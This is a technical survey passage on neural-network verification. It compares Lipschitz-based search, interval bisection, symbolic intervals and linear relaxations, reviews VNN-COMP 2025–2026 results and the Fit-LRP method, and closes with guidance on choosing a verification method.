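Some images that the paper reports as "falsified" may not have real counterexamples. For shearing on the two-layer network, using one line verified 20% of the images and falsified 80%, while using two lines verified 26% and falsified 74%. If both tests used the same 50 images, three went from falsified to verified. Assuming the later proofs are sound, the counterexamples for those three were points in the extra space between the lines and the true curves, not real sheared images.

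The verifier improved on DeepG's published results more than the second line did. DeepG certified 54.2% of CIFAR-10 images under combined rotation and shearing. With VENUS, single lines certified 65.0% in 239.5 seconds per image, and double lines certified 66.0% in 204.9 seconds. For digits rotated by up to 30°, DeepG certified 87.8%, single lines 90.8% and double lines 92.9%.

### Faster bounds and moving cameras

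Cohen and colleagues keep DeepG's mathematics but drop its adaptive search. Their tool, Super-DeepG, divides the angle range into equal parts and bounds all of them at once on a graphics processor. Both tools certified 98% of digits against rotations of up to 30°, but DeepG took 210.72 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40. Both certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 10°, with DeepG taking 2,389.70 seconds per image and Super-DeepG taking 7.58. DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so the hardware accounts for part of the difference in speed.

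The speed makes it practical to verify many narrow ranges separately, which helped more than using better lines. On the rotated digits, the two-line method certified 91 of 100 images with 6° ranges, and Super-DeepG certified 86. With 1° ranges, Super-DeepG certified 98.

Another approach puts the transformation in front of the network as extra layers, so that an ordinary verifier can treat the angle as an input. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes Semantify-NN, an earlier tool that does this. But bounding every sine, cosine and maximum separately gives loose results. On the CIFAR-10 rotations, Cohen and colleagues found that FGV, a fast tool that bounds them this way, never got above 23%, although it did as well as theirs on a network trained for it.

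The computation needed by the sound methods still grows with the number of parameters. When there are several parameters, Super-DeepG divides each one's range into N parts, giving Nᵈ cells for d parameters. With N = 250, two shifts give 62,500 cells and four parameters give about 3.9 billion. The published tests use one or two parameters.

Durand and colleagues extend the pixel bounds to a camera that moves in front of a flat object, such as a traffic sign or a runway, and vary one of six motions at a time. Perspective requires dividing by a quantity that reaches zero at a certain angle, and the pixel's position has no Lipschitz constant near that angle. In their tests that angle was at least 72°, far outside the range they verified.

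On MNIST, they certified 76% of the images for a camera turn of up to 1°, 25% for 5° and none for 10°. For a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of the test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°. They certified none of the traffic-sign cases, but 178 of those runs timed out.

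## Choosing between Lipschitz search and interval bisection

The splitting loop accepts any valid lower bound, so the choice between Lipschitz search and interval bisection depends on how tight each method's bound is on a typical box and how long it takes to compute. Both methods split the input box, so they slow down sharply with each added input dimension.

### Plain intervals against multiplied weights

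Interval propagation computes two numbers per neuron instead of one, so it takes about twice as long per box as an ordinary evaluation. For a ReLU network, its bound is never worse than a Lipschitz bound whose constant comes from multiplying the sizes of the weights.

Let |W| be the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value, and let r be the list of a box's half-widths around its centre c. Multiplying through the layers gives the Lipschitz bound

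w(c) ± |W_N| × … × |W₁| r.

Interval propagation never gives a limit outside this range. Let x be the vector of a layer's values at the centre, and let ρ be r multiplied by the absolute matrices up to that layer. We prove one layer at a time that the lower limits l and upper limits u satisfy l ≥ x − ρ and u ≤ x + ρ at every neuron.

1. At the input, x = c and ρ = r, and the limits are exactly c − r and c + r.
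2. Suppose the claim holds for one layer's outputs. The lower limit of a weighted sum in the next layer combines l with the positive weights and u with the negative ones. It is therefore at least Wx + b − |W|ρ, where b is the list of fixed numbers that the layer adds. The upper limit follows in the same way.
3. ReLU never falls as its input rises, and it never increases a difference. So ReLU(l) ≥ ReLU(x − ρ) ≥ ReLU(x) − ρ, and likewise for u.

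Tanh has both properties used in step 3, so the proof covers it too. For a sigmoid layer, the constant gets an extra factor of ¼.

The L1 and L∞ norms of a matrix depend only on the absolute values of its entries, so multiplying those norms gives a bound at least as loose as the one above. A centre-bound search that gets K from either norm product therefore never closes a box that plain intervals would leave open. The same holds for the sawtooth between two neighbouring points p and q on a ReLU network with one input, with the average of the values at p and q replacing the value at the centre. Step 3 then also requires each neuron's values at p and q to differ by at most 2ρ, which the Lipschitz bound guarantees.

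The L2 norm is an exception because it takes the signs of the weights into account. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of numbers by 45° and adds a bias large enough to keep every ReLU active. Eight layers rotate the pair through a full circle, so each output equals an input plus a constant. On an input square of half-width r, the product of the layers' L2 norms is 1, which gives a bound of ±1.41r. Interval bounds grow by a factor of 1.41 at every layer and end at ±16r.

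A Lipschitz search can therefore win only with a constant tighter than the absolute-weight product, such as one from LipSDP.

### What each bound misses

The ramp f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) shows where each method loses precision. The product of its absolute weight matrices is 2, while its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1.

| Interval | True range | Plain intervals | K = 2 | K = 1 | Symbolic intervals or a local constant |
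|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −2.5 to 3.5 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |

From −2 to −1, both neurons are off. Interval propagation detects this as it passes bounds through the network, and it gives the exact answer. A global Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest part of the ramp, even on intervals where the function is flat.

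For inputs from 2 to 3, both neurons are on and rise at the same rate, so their difference is constant. Interval propagation keeps only each neuron's range, 2 to 3 for the first and 1 to 2 for the second, so its bounds on the difference include the impossible case where the first is at its lowest while the second is at its highest. The Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a tighter bound because it was derived using the fact that both neurons share an input, but it still allows a slope of 1 where the true slope is 0.

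With ten ramps in a row, interval arithmetic on inputs from 2 to 3 gives output bounds of −1 to 2, because every ReLU clips the bounds again. The Lipschitz bounds are −511 to 513 with the norm product of 1,024, and still 0.5 to 1.5 with the best Lipschitz constant.

On small boxes, most neurons are either on throughout or off throughout, so interval propagation behaves like a Lipschitz bound whose constant comes only from the absolute weights of the active neurons. A user can compare this constant with K before choosing a method. One way is to draw a few hundred small boxes at random and, for each box, compute how far below the centre value the interval propagation bound lies, then divide that by KR, the corresponding drop for the centre bound. If the typical ratio is ½, a Lipschitz search needs about 2ⁿ times as many boxes as interval bisection for n inputs, or 32 times as many for five.

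### Symbolic intervals and ReluVal

Symbolic intervals restore the lost correlations by giving each neuron a formula in the inputs instead of a lower and an upper bound. On the interval from 2 to 3, the ramp's neurons have the formulas x and x − 1. The program substitutes the limits on x only at the end, so it computes their difference as exactly 1. If no neuron is undecided on the box, the network is linear there and the symbolic bound is exact, so no Lipschitz constant can improve on it.

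ReluVal, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines this bound with bisection of the input box. If a neuron could be on or off within a box, ReluVal usually has to replace the neuron's formula with fixed limits. Both neurons are in this state between −1 and 2, so the table shows no gain there. After enough splits, most boxes have few such neurons left.

ReluVal also computes an interval for the slope of the output with respect to each input, in the same way as the Jacobian pass described earlier. It uses these slope intervals in two ways:

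- It multiplies each input's largest possible slope by the width of the box in that dimension and splits the dimension with the largest product. An input with little influence then stays whole.
- It looks for inputs whose slope keeps the same sign throughout the box. Suppose the slope lies between 0.2 and 1.5 for the first input and between −0.4 and 0.6 for the second. The output always rises with the first input, so a minimum must lie at that input's lower limit. The search can fix it there and continue over the second input alone.

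If the output always rises or always falls with three of a box's five inputs, fixing those three at the appropriate endpoints leaves a two-dimensional problem. A global Lipschitz constant does not allow this shortcut because it bounds the size of a slope but not its sign. A Lipschitz search that runs a Jacobian pass on every box can use the shortcut, but it then differs little from interval bisection.

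### Linear relaxations

Current verifiers improve on ReluVal by keeping a formula even for undecided neurons, enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum v lies between −1 and 2, its output is at most ⅔(v + 1) and at least αv, for any α between 0 and 1. The verifiers pass such lines through the whole network to obtain linear lower and upper bounds on the output. α-CROWN, part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, chooses the slopes α by gradient ascent.

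For the ramp between −1 and 2, the second neuron's output is at most ⅓(x + 1). Choosing α = ⅓ for the first neuron gives the lower bound

⅓x − ⅓(x + 1) = −⅓.

A similar choice gives an upper bound of 4/3, so the enclosure is 1.67 wide. In that row of the table, the bound from K = 2 is 6 wide and the other methods' bounds are 3 wide.

These bounds also tighten faster than the centre bound as boxes shrink. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, the gap between the lines shrinks with the square of the box's width, like the error of the first-order bound. For ReLU, the gap disappears once the box is small enough that the neuron is always on or always off within it.

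### DeepGO's claim on ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 hidden neurons but only five inputs, which should suit a method that splits inputs. Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO performed about as well on these networks as BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that splits the input box and bounds each part with a linear relaxation. They also found DeepGO faster than Reluplex and two other solvers.

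Ruan and colleagues took the other tools' running times from an earlier paper, which used a desktop computer with 32 GB of memory. They ran DeepGO on a laptop with 16 GB, which probably put it at a disadvantage. A bigger problem is that they do not say in their discussion which networks and properties the test covered, or whether K was certified or estimated. If K was estimated, DeepGO had an easier task than BaB. They also say that DeepGO's strength is handling large networks, not speed on small ones like these.

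The other direct comparison, ReachLipBnB's timings against ReachLP, leaves the question open too because it gives no sizes for the resulting sets.

The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, enough for a centre-bound search to process 1.7 million boxes at 0.07 milliseconds per box. By the flat-function count for five inputs, the search would finish in time only if K were at most roughly 16 times the safety margin, with the edges of the input box scaled to length 1. Hardware 1,000 times as fast would raise this limit only to about 62. Real networks are not flat, so some properties would be easier, but a norm product over seven layers of weights will usually be far above either figure.

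### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

*VNN-COMP* is the field's annual contest, in which the organizers run every tool on the same problems with equal-cost hardware. α,β-CROWN won in 2025, when eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again in 2026, and that the best tools in both years combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

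None of the descriptions of the 13 tools in 2026 mentions using a Lipschitz constant to guide the search. DeepGO and ReachLipBnB were not among the tools, so there are no results for them. The absence of Lipschitz-based tools suggests that nobody currently maintains one to compete with general verifiers.

The organizers list seven of the 2026 problem sets as having at most six inputs, the only range where Lipschitz search is practical. The last column omits SobolBox, whose safety claims are not proofs.

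| Problem set | Inputs | Network parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Tools that settled all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 32 | 4 |
| CCTSDB | 2 | 100,000 | 39 | 39 | 4 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 3 |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 20 | 0 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
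| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 2 |

The cGAN set is close to the case for which Ruan and colleagues recommended DeepGO. A generator network turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the distance to it. The combined network is large, but only five inputs vary, each over a small range. α,β-CROWN and a tool called Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 problems, eight of them with proofs.

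Ruan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the other tools, apart from Sherlock, could handle only hundreds of neurons, and that all of them were limited to ReLU and, in some cases, max-pooling layers. The leading verifiers no longer have either limit. α,β-CROWN accepts sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions as well as transformer networks. It also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those properties let all 150,528 input values vary, which is too many for any input-splitting search to handle.

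### Tight bounds and splitting need each other

Two of the simpler entries show what splitting and tight bounds each contribute. Agate, an early version of a new tool, proves properties with plain interval propagation and input splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, uses linear relaxations but never splits. Of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that the leading tools proved, Agate proved 85 and SuperSimple 54. PyRAT, which combines tighter bounds with branch and bound on the inputs, proved all 139.

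PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 problems. Agate proved only three of them, in 38, 51 and 97 seconds. Agate's unfinished code may explain some of this difference. But by the containment proof, a centre bound with an L1 or L∞ norm product would be no tighter than Agate's on the same boxes, so a Lipschitz search using that bound would probably fail on most of those problems too.

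SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It samples points, improves the lowest and highest values by local search, and reports that a property holds if the values found stay within the permitted range. Like a Lipschitz search with an estimated constant, it relies on what the samples happen to show. Black-box search over a few inputs is often right. The organizers counted 204 of SobolBox's claims that a property holds as correct, and no other tool refuted any of them. On cGAN, however, SobolBox answered all 21 problems but found only 10 of the 12 known violations. It received two penalties there, almost certainly because two of its 11 claims of safety were wrong.

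The LSNC-ReLU benchmark shows that even a small network with six inputs can be hard to verify. Each of its 80 problems is to determine whether a controller keeps a model of a two-dimensional quadrotor stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, 68 of them with proofs, while PyRAT and NNV found some violations but proved nothing. The shape of the input set may explain the difficulty. Each problem concerns a ring of states between two levels of a Lyapunov function, and a tool that works with boxes has to cover the ring with many small ones.

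### Fit-LRP

*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to handle regions that are not boxes. A verifier with a linear upper bound on the output normally takes the bound's maximum over a box, which occurs at a corner. If the region of interest has slanted sides, that corner may lie outside it.

Suppose a property requires the output to be negative wherever x + y ≤ 1 in the unit square, and the linear upper bound on the output is x + y − 1.2. The bound reaches 0.8 at the square's far corner, so a box-based verifier has to split the square. But the bound's maximum over the region where x + y ≤ 1 is −0.2, which proves the property without splitting. Fit-LRP finds this maximum by solving a small linear program. If the region has a hole or a dent, Fit-LRP divides it into convex pieces, solves one program per piece and keeps the highest result.

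Yarbrough and colleagues tested this on three controlled systems. The first is a spacecraft approaching a dock, where position and velocity must stay within octagons. For the slanted sides, the upper bound is 23.1 over the box and −0.82 over the exact region, so Fit-LRP needs no splits. The other two tests verify Lyapunov functions for a robot arm and for an epidemic spreading over a network, both with tanh controllers. The Lyapunov function is a ReLU network that divides the states into about 3,000 regions with slanted sides. Each table cell gives the number of branches and the running time.

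| System | States | α,β-CROWN on the whole set, with a graphics processor | α,β-CROWN region by region, on one processor core | Fit-LRP, on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 4 | 21, 7.5 s | 28, 6.6 s | 8, 3.0 s |
| Robot arm | 4 | 56.5 million, 7.6 h | 303,942, 2.7 h | 135,290, 2.3 h |
| Epidemic | 8 | 127.3 million, 7.1 h | 474,538, 1.7 h | 38,356, 1.2 h |

All the methods split the widest input dimension, so differences in the number of branches come from the problem's formulation and the bounds. Yarbrough and colleagues report a 6.1-fold speed-up over the GPU baseline on the epidemic problem. Most of it comes from treating the regions separately, which alone makes α,β-CROWN 4.2 times as fast. Fit-LRP adds a further factor of about 1.5.

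Adding Fit-LRP's linear programs to α,β-CROWN reduces the number of branches much more than the running time, with twelve times fewer branches on the epidemic model. The time probably falls less because each region takes a fixed amount of time regardless of branching. About 1.5 seconds per region plus 4 milliseconds per branch would fit both the total time and the time for the slowest region. The linear programs help most where the quantity that must stay negative comes close to zero. In the robot arm's hardest region, it comes within 0.00005 of zero, and the linear programs cut the number of branches from 36,372 to 1,890.

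For someone choosing a method, the epidemic model's eight state dimensions matter more than the speed-up. Wei and colleagues' verification of an eight-state robot arm took 9.5 hours with higher-order Lipschitz bounds, on networks built to make those bounds small. The two problems are too different for a fair comparison, but linear relaxations handled the epidemic model's eight inputs without any restriction on the network's Lipschitz constant.

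### Which method to use

The evidence favours linear relaxations with input splits when a network's weights are available and a current verifier supports its layers. Lipschitz search remains useful when either condition fails or when a small Lipschitz constant is already known.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Weights available, supported layers, up to about eight inputs over wide ranges | Linear relaxations with input splits |
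| Weights available, hundreds or thousands of inputs that each vary slightly | Linear relaxations with activation splits |
| Part of the system is a layer or simulator that the verifier cannot read, but its steepness has a proved limit | Lipschitz search, up to about four inputs |
| Network built to have a small constant, two inputs | Centre bound |
| Network built to have a small constant, more inputs, smooth activations | First- or second-order bounds |
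| Rotation, shift or similar change to an image, one or two parameters | Proved bounds on each pixel, then a verifier |
| No weights and no trusted constant | Search for violations, with no claim of proof |

The limit of four inputs is a rule of thumb based on the earlier box counts for a flat function with K = 5 and a slack of 0.1. A wide safety margin or a sharp minimum can raise the limit. If the margin is narrower or K is in the hundreds, even three inputs may be too many.

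Network size is now rarely a reason to choose Lipschitz search. The exception is a network that does not fit into the verifier's memory, since the centre bound needs only ordinary evaluations. The user also needs a certified Lipschitz constant for that network, which is often the harder part.

The activation function matters mainly because it determines which bounds can be used. ReLU networks can't use the first- and second-order bounds, but they suit symbolic methods. For tanh and sigmoid networks, the bounds from both approaches tighten at a similar rate as boxes shrink, so both are worth trying.

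A user who already has a tight L2 constant from LipSDP can combine the two methods by taking the higher of their lower bounds on each box. The result is still a valid bound, and the Lipschitz bound takes only one extra evaluation. Combining them is pointless on a ReLU network if the Lipschitz constant is an L1 or L∞ norm product.

If the result has to serve as a proof, the choice of tool matters as well as the choice of method. In 2026 the organizers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN, so it is sensible to confirm an important result with a second, independent verifier. PyRAT's developers say that its analysis also accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

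A Lipschitz search has an advantage here because its proof is simple to check. The proof consists of a list of boxes, the network's value at the centre of each box, and the constant K. A reviewer can confirm that the boxes cover the input set, evaluate the network again and redo the subtraction, without trusting the search program. The certificate for K must be checked separately, which for LipSDP means confirming that one matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Most general verifiers do not yet have to supply a comparable proof, and Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.
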